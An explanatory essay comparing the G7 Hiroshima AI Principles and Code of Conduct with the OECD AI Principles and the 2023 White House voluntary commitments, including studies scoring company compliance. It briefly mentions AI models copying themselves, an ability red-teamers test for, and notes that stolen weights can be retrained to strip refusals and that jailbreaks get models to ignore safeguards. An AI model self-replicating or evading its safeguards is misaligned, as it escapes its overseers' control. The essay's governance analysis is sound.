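# The G7's guiding principles for developers of advanced AI, and how they compare with national safety commitments

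## The events of 2023 and the terms used

In May 2023 the Group of Seven (G7) began the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on the governance of artificial intelligence. The G7 is an informal forum of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union takes part in its meetings. On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders published two texts for organisations that develop the most capable AI systems. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* (the Hiroshima Principles) lists eleven guiding principles. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima Code) is a voluntary code that expands the same eleven points into more detailed actions.

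Neither text creates a legal duty. Both came out in 2023, after the White House had announced voluntary commitments by AI companies in July and while the EU was finishing its AI Act.

### Foundation models, weights and red-teaming

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data, such as a large share of the text on the public internet, that people can adapt to many tasks. The same model can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about a rash. Many foundation models are also generative AI, meaning they produce new text, images, sound or code on request. The organisation that builds the model is the developer, and a bank that uses the model in its customer service chat is a deployer. The bank can write instructions for the model and filter its answers, but it usually cannot see how the developer trained it. A flaw in the model can appear in every product built on it.

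Model weights are numbers, billions of them or more, that training gradually adjusts to improve a model's output. They hold what the model has learned and are stored as files, so anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on their own machines. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them and cannot take them back. Someone who steals weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it further to remove its refusals. This is why the Hiroshima Principles list weights among the things a developer should secure.

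Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Testers might try to talk a model into explaining how to make a weapon, or into revealing personal data from its training material. The developer then fixes the weaknesses they found, and the testers try again. Failing to find more weaknesses does not prove that none remain.

The G7 text uses the terms "red-teaming" and "model weights" without explaining them. It defines "advanced AI systems" almost circularly, as "the most advanced AI systems", including the leading foundation models and generative AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, suggest that the governments wanted to leave room for later advances in the technology. That seems right, but because the text gives no threshold of size, spending or computing power, an organisation has to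 decide for itself whether its model counts.

A company can train a model in California and have users in Osaka and Milan the same day. The developer's home government can inspect the company or pass laws that bind it directly. Other governments, whose citizens are also affected, have weaker tools, mainly conditions on access to their markets. If every government sets its own conditions, developers must follow several sets of rules that may impose nearly the same requirements in different forms. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that most companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries, and they argue that compatible rules there would spare developers duplicate compliance costs. The seven countries also accounted for about 26 percent of world GDP in 2023.

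Dependence on foreign models has since raised a different worry about access. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that European governments pressed Washington at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026 over its restrictions on who may use advanced American models. The compromise was a "trusted partners" formula, under which chosen states or companies get access if they accept conditions on use and oversight.

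### Principles, company commitments and law

Governments have tried to guide AI developers with three kinds of instrument: principles, commitments and binding law. Principles are meant for everyone in a field, whether or not they have agreed to them. The 2019 AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are an example. Commitments are specific promises that individual companies agree to, such as those AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. Binding law creates legal duties through statutes, regulations and treaties. The main example here is the EU AI Act, whose rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes the Act as by far the most comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world.

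Principles and company commitments are both soft law. They are meant to guide conduct, but no court or regulator can enforce them as such. In practice, an outsider can check a named company's promise against its record, but a principle addressed to all developers doesn't show which of them accepted it.

The words "as such" matter because soft law can gain force in other ways, several of which Habuka and Socol de la Osa list. A company may base its internal governance on a code, or follow the code because it expects similar regulation. A court may take a code into account when deciding liability for harm. Two firms may also refer to a code in a private contract, and a judge would then enforce the code's terms as part of that contract. Still, Habuka and Socol de la Osa are clear that soft law alone does not guarantee compliance.

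The Hiroshima Principles belong with the principles for everyone, but the Hiroshima Code is harder to classify. The G7 governments call the code "voluntary guidance" for any organisation at the frontier of the technology, which resembles a set of principles, but they also ask organisations to commit to it. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), published the same day as the code, described governments urging their companies to sign up to testing, stronger cybersecurity and watermarks. The code therefore started as a general text and could become a set of commitments by named companies only as they signed up.

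### From the Hiroshima summit to the December framework

Generative AI was already a political subject when the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima on 19–21 May 2023. That week Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate panel that government intervention would be "critical", and earlier in the month members of the European Parliament had taken a first step towards EU-wide rules, as RTÉ reported. In the preamble to its communiqué of 20 May, the G7 (2023) promised to advance discussions on AI governance and on interoperability, the degree to which complying with one jurisdiction's rules helps an organisation comply with another's.

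The G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" through a working group, together with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international partnership on responsible AI, and to hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reproduces the suggested topics: governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, foreign information manipulation including disinformation, and responsible use. The list does not include the theft of model weights or dangerous capabilities, both of which are in the principles that the leaders published five months later.

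The digital and technology ministers met by video for an hour on 7 September. They welcomed *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), a background report that the OECD had compiled over the summer. It is based on a questionnaire to the G7 members about the risks and opportunities they saw in generative AI, and the OECD presents their answers as a snapshot of the first half of 2023.

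Disinformation ranked first among the risks and privacy third, according to testimony that Philippe Dufresne, Canada's Privacy Commissioner, gave to a parliamentary committee on 25 October (openparliament.ca, 2023). In another statement about the same report, also on openparliament.ca, he listed disinformation, copyright, privacy, and exaggerated bias and discrimination, in that order, which suggests that copyright came second. His account of the ranking is second-hand, but he probably did not skew it in favour of his own field, since he placed privacy third. The ministers' own statement of 7 September (G7, 2023) lists transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety as key concerns "amongst others", without ranking them.

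In that statement the ministers also called a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and set out ten candidate principles. The ten included watermarking of AI-generated content, which fits the worry about disinformation. They did not include copyright and data protection, which the ministers said they would continue to consider. By the end of October the two had become the eleventh principle.

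On 30 October the G7 leaders issued a short statement, the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). They welcomed the principles and the code, promised to review and update both, and called on developers to commit to the code. They also said they looked forward to the AI Safety Summit the UK was to host two days later, and told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

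The ministers endorsed that framework on 1 December. Accounts sometimes run the two dates together: the background text of CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a web page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, puts the whole framework on 30 October, while the timeline on the same page has it right. The Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, to give it its full name, has four parts, which the G7 (2023) ministers set out in an attachment to their December statement:

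- the OECD's background report of September;
- the guiding principles, now in two versions, one for developers and a new one for "all AI actors";
- the code of conduct for developers;
- project-based cooperation, for example on ways to authenticate content and to label what AI has generated.

The version for all AI actors extends the eleven principles to anyone who designs, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate". It states that only developers can apply some of them. It also adds a twelfth principle, under which people and organisations should improve digital literacy and share information about emerging risks. The ministers wrote that users of open-source advanced AI are not exempt.

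The framework came with a work plan for 2024, when Italy would take over the G7 presidency. The ministers intended to win support from other governments, press developers to commit to the code, and work out with the OECD how to monitor compliance. They also planned a website listing the organisations that had committed.

### What the EU, Japan and the United States wanted

The G7 publishes what its members agree on but not their negotiations, so the national positions behind the code are hard to establish. The best evidence on Japan, which held the presidency, is indirect. On 4 July, The Japan Times (2023) quoted an unnamed official close to Tokyo's deliberations, who said that Japan leaned towards softer rules than the EU's and would probably end up closer to the American approach. The official linked this to economic growth and Japan's ambitions in advanced chips. The remarks concern Japan's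 own AI policy. They make it plausible that Japan wanted a voluntary code from the G7, but the official did not say so.

The EU was in a different position because it already had a law on the way, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. On 13 October 2023 the Commission opened a survey of stakeholders on the draft principles to define the EU's position within the G7, according to the headline of Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on international AI guidelines*. When the leaders published the final texts, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presented them as a complement "at international level" to the binding rules then under negotiation in Brussels, so the Commission did not treat the code as a substitute for its law. This does not show what the Commission asked for in the talks. There is also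 little evidence of what the United States asked for, beyond the Japanese official's passing comparison.

An undated draft on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office, the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, already has eleven principles, but small differences from the final text suggest where the bargaining led. The draft covers "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI", while the final version covers only the "most advanced". The final text adds "where technically feasible" to the duty to develop watermarks and similar mechanisms. The draft's eleventh principle asked for "data input controls and audits" and said organisations "should commit" to safeguards on personal data and copyrighted material. The final text refers instead to "measures and protections" and omits audits. It also drops a flat statement that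 organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "violate human rights", but keeps a warning against "substantial risks" to human rights.

Most of these edits loosen the text, but a few tighten it. The final version adds evaluation reports to the information that developers should share, and lists accountability as a purpose of public reporting. Neither version records who asked for which change, so attributing the softer wording to Washington or to the companies would be a guess.

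The G7 members agreed early on that they could use different types of instrument. In September their ministers wrote that jurisdictions could apply the principles through legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a mixture. This allowed the EU to legislate without requiring Japan to do the same.

### Organisations, not states

The G7 governments "call on organizations" to follow the Hiroshima Principles, and they count universities, civil society groups and public bodies as organisations alongside companies. The principles therefore apply to a government agency that trains its own advanced model, but only as a developer. In the principles, the governments do not ask any state to pass a law, set up a regulator or stop a dangerous release.

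One sentence in the introduction does concern states, which are to abide by their existing obligations under international human rights law. The G7 draft had states "ensure" respect for human rights, but the final version weakened this to "promote".

The governments themselves promised mainly to keep the texts up to date and to propose ways of monitoring developers. They also described the principles as guidance for organisations to follow while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, but they gave no date for those rules and did not promise to make them binding. Countries outside the G7 can support the process through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024 and which had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026, according to CAIDP. Membership is also voluntary, and joining places no legal duty on a country's developers.

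## The OECD AI Principles of 2019

The G7 governments say the Hiroshima Principles build on an older text, the OECD's AI Principles. The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, including all seven G7 members. Its ministers adopted the AI Principles in May 2019, three and a half years before the release of ChatGPT, in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

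More than fifty experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work out the substance of the principles. Government delegates then turned the experts' paper into the final text. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports, based on one anonymous interview with a government representative to the OECD, that the South Korean chairman steered the talks towards a text the United States could accept.

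### Five principles for everyone, five for governments

Half of the recommendation is for everyone involved with AI, and above all for "AI actors", the OECD's term for people and organisations that play an active part in a system's life, from design to retirement. In their current wording, the five principles in this half cover:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet;
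- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: AI actors should respect these throughout a system's life;
- transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI, and be able to understand and challenge its output;
- robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk, even under foreseeable misuse;
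- accountability: AI actors should answer for how their systems work, keep records and manage risks.

The other half of the OECD principles recommends that governments invest in AI research, widen access to data, computing power and know-how, and adapt their rules so that trustworthy AI can move from the laboratory into use. It also recommends that they prepare workers for changes in the labour market and co-operate with other countries, for example on technical standards. The Hiroshima Principles have no counterpart to these recommendations.

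### A political commitment by 48 adherents

The OECD Council, where the member governments sit, can adopt Decisions or Recommendations. Decisions legally bind every member that did not abstain. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD regards it as a political commitment and expects governments that adhere to it to "do their best" to implement it. Companies cannot adhere, and the Council only "calls on" them to apply the principles.

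Forty-two countries initially adopted the principles, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), and six of them were outside the OECD at the time. The OECD (2024) counted 46 adherents in December 2023: its 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The EU had joined by May 2024, and Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) counts ten adherents from outside the OECD, for a total of 48. The OECD's overview page still gave 47 in July 2026, probably because nobody had updated it.

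In June 2019, at their summit in Osaka, the G20 leaders took up a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. The OECD's accounts differ on whether the leaders "welcomed" or "endorsed" the principles, but they are not binding in either case. Through the G20, the principles reached China, India and Russia, which were not on the OECD's list of adherents in December 2023.

The Global Partnership on AI, which joined forces with the OECD in July 2024, requires countries that want to become members to adhere to the OECD AI Principles, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI*.

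It is harder to tell whether the principles change what governments do. The OECD found that 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy by January 2024 and three more were developing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD treats such figures as signs of progress, but governments had many other reasons to write a strategy in those years, and the OECD relies largely on what they report about themselves. Better evidence is that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD their strategies draw on the principles.

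### How the definition of an AI system entered EU law

The principles have influenced binding law most clearly through their definition of an AI system. A law on AI needs such a definition to establish which products it covers. The 2019 definition described a machine that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. This fitted a credit-scoring tool better than a chatbot, which produces text and whose objectives come partly from training data.

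On 8 November 2023, nine days after the G7 published the Hiroshima Principles, the OECD Council replaced its definition of an AI system. The term now means a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs include "content", so the definition covers generative AI. A system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and its input may come from people or from other machines. The OECD also added that systems differ in how far they adapt after deployment.

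The EU AI Act contains the same ten words, as does the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The OECD told its Council in April 2024 that both had adopted its updated definition, and *OECD updates AI principles*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms this for the Act. As late as September 2026, Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, presented a draft resolution urging states to ratify the convention so that it could enter into force. The OECD also lists the United States and the United Nations as users of its definition, but its list includes use in guidance as well as in legislation.

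The EU borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system but set its own duties for the makers of these systems instead of adopting those in the OECD text. The Act's rules for developers of foundation models depend on another term, "general-purpose AI model", which the OECD does not define. The main benefit of sharing a definition is interoperability. A company that has determined whether its product is an AI system under one law need not do so again under another with the same wording, at least until courts interpret the words differently. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post on the later revision of the principles, expresses the hope that national rules will be "different but not conflicting".

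### The 2024 revision and its critics

On 3 May 2024 the OECD's ministers revised the principles. The OECD (2024) gave the rise of general-purpose and generative AI as the main reason. It had prepared the revision partly by asking adherents about the risks of advanced AI, with questions taken from the questionnaire it had used for the G7's Hiroshima process, which had itself built on the OECD's work.

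Several changes concern how people use generative AI. AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. Their safeguards should cover uses that the maker did not intend, as well as intentional and unintentional misuse. AI actors should also explain what a system can and cannot do. The ministers added intellectual property and labour rights to the risks that AI actors should manage. They also moved record-keeping and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, because they considered both relevant to all the principles.

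Another addition is that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD linked this to discussions at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 about humans losing control over AI. That link seems at odds with the OECD blog post *Evolving with innovation*, which maintains that the principles address tangible risks "rather than hypothetical scenarios".

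The Center for AI and Digital Policy argued that the revision weakened the OECD's language on contesting adverse decisions and on algorithmic bias, according to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024).

The provisions on contesting decisions partly support this. The 2019 version said people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome "based on plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 version still entitles them to information that lets them challenge the output. But the plain account of factors and logic is now meant to help people understand the output, and AI actors need to give it only "where feasible and useful", which gives developers an excuse if their models are hard to explain. However, the account should now also cover the sources of the data. The OECD presented the new wording as a clarification.

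The change on bias is smaller. AI actors once had to manage the risk of "bias" and now have to manage "harmful bias". The OECD's closest thing to a reply came in April, before the criticism, when it explained that it meant bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. This is defensible, since every model has statistical biases and many do no damage. However, it leaves the developer to judge, at least at first, which ones are harmful.

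### A developer about to release a model in 2023

A more general complaint is that the principles are too vague to use. *Has generative AI made our best privacy principles obsolete?*, an outside contribution to StateScoop, calls them "almost comically hesitant" compared with the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines. It singles out the proviso that AI actors should do what is appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. Some form of that proviso appears in four of the five principles in the 2019 version.

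How much the vagueness matters depends on the decisions a developer faces. Suppose a company has trained a new foundation model and plans to release it in October 2023, while the 2019 wording is still in force, through a public chat service and paid access for businesses. The OECD counts model building as part of an AI system's lifecycle, so the company is an AI actor and the principles apply to it.

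A company applying the OECD principles to a new model first has to decide what to test. Under the safety principle, a system should function appropriately under "foreseeable use or misuse" as well as in normal use, so the company cannot test only the uses it advertises. If it can foresee that people will ask the model for help breaking into computers, it should find out how the model responds. It should also manage risks continuously, including risks to privacy and digital security, so one check before launch would not be enough. But the OECD does not list dangerous abilities to look for, mention red-teaming or outside testers, or define an "unreasonable" safety risk. If testers got working malware from the model in three out of a hundred attempts, the company could delay the release, or go ahead and monitor its users, and defend either choice under the same principle.

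When the company publishes the model, it must make sure that people know they are talking to an AI system. It must also give them "meaningful information" that fosters a general understanding of the system. Either a two-page summary or a long report with every test result might satisfy this. The company should be able to trace its datasets and decisions so that it can answer inquiries, but it can keep those records private. If a bank uses the model to help decide on loans, a rejected applicant should be able to challenge the outcome. The bank and the developer would have to agree on who explains the decision, because the OECD makes accountability depend on each actor's role.

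The principles give the least guidance on model weights, which neither the 2019 nor the 2024 version mentions. Digital security is among the risks to manage, so a developer would struggle to justify leaving the weights on an unprotected server. The developer still decides whether to prepare for a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, and whether to keep the weights private at all. The 2024 clause on decommissioning makes publishing them harder to defend, since a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's machines, but that clause applies only "as appropriate".

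None of the principles specifies when a company should not release a model at all. Sharma would like the OECD text to call explicitly for "no-go" decisions, but he is concerned with systems that cannot do what their makers claim, such as software that supposedly reads emotions from faces. Models that are dangerous because they work very well are a different problem.

The OECD's bloggers defend the loose wording by arguing that non-binding principles let each government adapt them to its own circumstances, at a pace it can manage. That argument is reasonable for governments, but it does little to help a developer whose government has not yet filled in the details. The OECD has since published due diligence guidance on AI for companies. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, describes the guidance as useful but disappointing because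 the final text does not identify the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment.

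## The White House voluntary commitments of 2023

In July 2023, three months before the G7 published its code, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists them in three pages, under the headings of safety, security and trust. The commitments cover red-teaming and model weights, neither of which the OECD principles mention.

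Under safety, the companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers;
2. work towards sharing information with governments and one another about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

Under security, they promised to:

3. invest in protecting proprietary and unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders;
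4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws.

Under trust, they promised to:

5. develop watermarks or other provenance mechanisms for AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and on which uses are appropriate;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop and deploy frontier AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

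Under the first commitment, testers should examine whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop, helps people find and exploit software flaws, or can copy itself, and what it can do when connected to tools or physical equipment. They should also look for societal risks such as bias. Under the third, companies should limit access to the weights to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. Much of this vocabulary reappears in the Hiroshima Principles.

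Other promises are narrow or vague. The fifth does not cover text, content that people can easily distinguish from reality, or the default voices of AI assistants. The seventh includes "protecting children" and "advancing privacy", with no indication of what a company should do about either.

The companies did not promise to hold back a model that did badly in its tests. The document's introduction describes a duty to ensure products are safe before release, but the commitments set no level of danger at which a company should stop. If testers found that a new model gave useful help with a pathogen, the company would have to include the finding in its public report, but only as far as it judged disclosure responsible.

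### Which models the commitments cover

Five of the eight commitments apply only to models or systems "in scope", which in July 2023 meant generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". These five deal with red-teaming, model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, watermarks and public reports. As examples of the frontier, the White House listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The five commitments therefore covered no model that was on the market when the companies signed.

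The White House changed which models the commitments covered when more companies signed in September. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, quote the new wording, which covers models that outperform the signing company's own "current most advanced model". The White House probably made the change because several of the new signatories were not competing to build the world's strongest model, so the July wording would have required very little of them.

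If Cohere, one of the September signatories, trained a model that beat all its earlier ones but was weaker than GPT-4, the September wording would cover it but the July wording would not. If OpenAI followed GPT-4 with a smaller, cheaper model that performed slightly worse, neither version would cover it, even if it became the model that most people used.

Read literally, the September wording has a gap of its own. A company might keep its strongest model in-house and release a weaker one that still outperforms everything on the market. The July wording covers the weaker model because it compares new models with those already released. The September wording does not cover it, because it compares new models with whatever the company has "produced", including the in-house model. Probably no one intended this.

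Neither version includes a measure of "overall more powerful", so each company has to judge for itself. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to the day of signing or the day of release. If it refers to the day of release, the threshold in the July wording rises whenever a more powerful model is released, and a company that always stays just behind the leader never has a model in scope.

### Sixteen signatories and no end date

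The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2023 the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was not publicly identified as a signatory, and that it is unclear whether the White House asked it to sign.

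All sixteen signatories made essentially the same promises, although their businesses are very different. Nvidia is best known for its chips, Scale AI labels data for other developers, and Palantir sells software platforms that run other companies' models.

The administration consulted twenty governments while developing the commitments, including every other member of the G7, and promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. At home, it called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The document has no end date and no procedure for leaving. The companies "intend" to keep to the commitments until binding rules on largely the same issues apply. The White House set up no mechanism for checking compliance.

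### What companies could show by the end of 2024

Journalists were among the first to check whether companies were keeping the commitments. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, gave the example of bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bug bounties, but these excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's excluded all problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the first commitment names that ability. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking skills, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

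Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive assessment. They broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text. The third commitment, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the model weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. They scored sixteen companies on every indicator, giving 480 scores in total.

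A company earned a yes on an indicator if its own public documents gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers disregarded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and counted only evidence they had gathered by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model. Two of them scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent. The whole team discussed the rest. Unclear wording in the commitments was a major source of disagreement.

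The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, whereas the others had signed at least fifteen months before it.

The scores differ even more between commitments. The table shows the average score for each commitment and the number of companies that scored zero on it, based on Wang and colleagues' detailed results.

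| Commitment | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Security of model weights | 23% (17% in the study's summary) | 10 (11 in the summary) |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Watermarks and provenance | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |

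The high score for watermarks is partly an artefact of the scoring, because Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to the half of the companies that made no models producing sound or images. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84 percent, higher than the average for any other commitment, even though Apple scored zero.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks on the White House's list. They were also the only two companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

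The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of frontier AI. They averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information, but that accounts for at most seven percentage points of the gap. A more likely explanation is that the commitments suit companies that build frontier models. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent.

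### Why a zero does not prove a breach

A zero in the study means the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it without publishing anything. Only the sixth commitment requires companies to report publicly, so a company could fully keep the other seven and still score zero on them.

The problem is worst for model weights. A detailed account of who can access the weights and how they are protected would help a thief, so a careful company has good reason not to publish one. The commitment also covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, and a developer that publishes its weights has little left to protect after release. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, scored zero.

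An inquiry by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, shows how far a score can differ from a company's own account. In December 2024 the center asked companies for written statements on their progress on the White House commitments and a separate accord about AI and elections. It published the replies in one file, Schrantz (2025), which opens with Ellen Schrantz's email on behalf of Amazon. Inflection, another company that scored zero for weight security, wrote that it encrypts its weights and lets only authorised staff handle them, after additional background checks. That is close to what the third commitment requires. Inflection replied in January 2025, after Wang and colleagues' cut-off, and nobody outside the company has confirmed its account.

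Wang and colleagues' summary gives an average of 17 percent for weight security, with eleven companies at zero, but their detailed tables produce 23 percent and ten zeros. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, because the summary lists it among the zeros and the tables give it full marks. In its reply in the Schrantz file, Palantir says that developing foundation models is not a core part of its business and that it has "limited exposure" to the problem of protecting weights, so neither score is informative about it. The companies that do build large models still did poorly, since none of them showed evidence on all three indicators.

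The need for secrecy only partly excuses that result. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider risk programme and required two people to approve sensitive access. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with controls on who could enter. These disclosures give a thief little help, and Wang and colleagues argue that other companies could publish as much without weakening their security.

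The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. OpenAI got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although Stein-Perlman had criticised its bounty programme a few months earlier for excluding the models. Either OpenAI had changed the programme in the meantime or the indicators were easy to satisfy.

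Even a perfect score would not show that the White House had changed how companies behaved. Companies already had commercial reasons to test their products and guard their most valuable files before July 2023, and the study has no earlier scores for comparison. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that these were not "game-changing commitments".

### Three recommendations for future commitments

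Wang and colleagues' first recommendation is that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. Without that, companies can judge their own compliance. Meta, for instance, maintained that it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. The White House text does not make clear which interpretation is correct.

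They also recommend tailoring commitments to each company, since identical promises make little sense for a developer of frontier models and a firm that mostly uses other companies' models. The White House did this better in a later set of commitments on AI-generated sexual images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

The third recommendation is public verification. Companies could publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment and, ideally, which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. Wang and colleagues praise a web page on which Anthropic matches its practices to its pledges, but add that such a page does not prove the practices are adequate.

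Of the three, verification would probably help the most. If companies had to publish evidence, vague wording and badly fitting promises would soon become obvious, whereas even a precise promise must be taken on trust if nobody can check it. But self-reports have limits too, as the Brennan Center's work suggests. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated only the elections accord, not the White House commitments, and relied on what companies wrote about themselves. An appendix on method, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that the center took the companies' claims as truthful and did not check them against outside sources.

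Only twelve of the accord's 27 signatories answered the center, though about 85 percent gave some information to Mark Warner, the US senator who then chaired the Intelligence Committee. The center concluded that future accords should require reporting and an independent audit, paid for from a common fund.

### After the change of administration

Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election after promising to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Before his inauguration, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stick to the commitments. Three gave a clear answer through spokespeople. Inflection confirmed that its commitments remained, Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce made general statements about responsible AI or working with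 the new government but did not directly answer yes or no. FedScoop reported no answer from the other seven.

The Brennan Center had asked instead about progress so far, so the replies it received are weaker evidence of what the companies intended to do next. Google, Inflection, OpenAI and Palantir went through the White House commitments one by one. Amazon and Stability AI answered more loosely, and Microsoft wrote only about the elections accord. Amazon's email is the most informative because Schrantz sent it on 28 January 2025, eight days after the inauguration. She wrote that the company continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments".

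Experts told FedScoop that they expected companies to face less pressure to be accountable. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution predicted that the new administration would not honour the commitments in full and that safety would become less of a priority. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of these areas, with or without the commitments.

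In early 2025 Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from the web page that Wang and colleagues had praised. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the deletion. The White House commitments on sexual images stayed on the page. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments. His statement was the only remedy, and the episode shows how easily a company can remove such a promise from public view.

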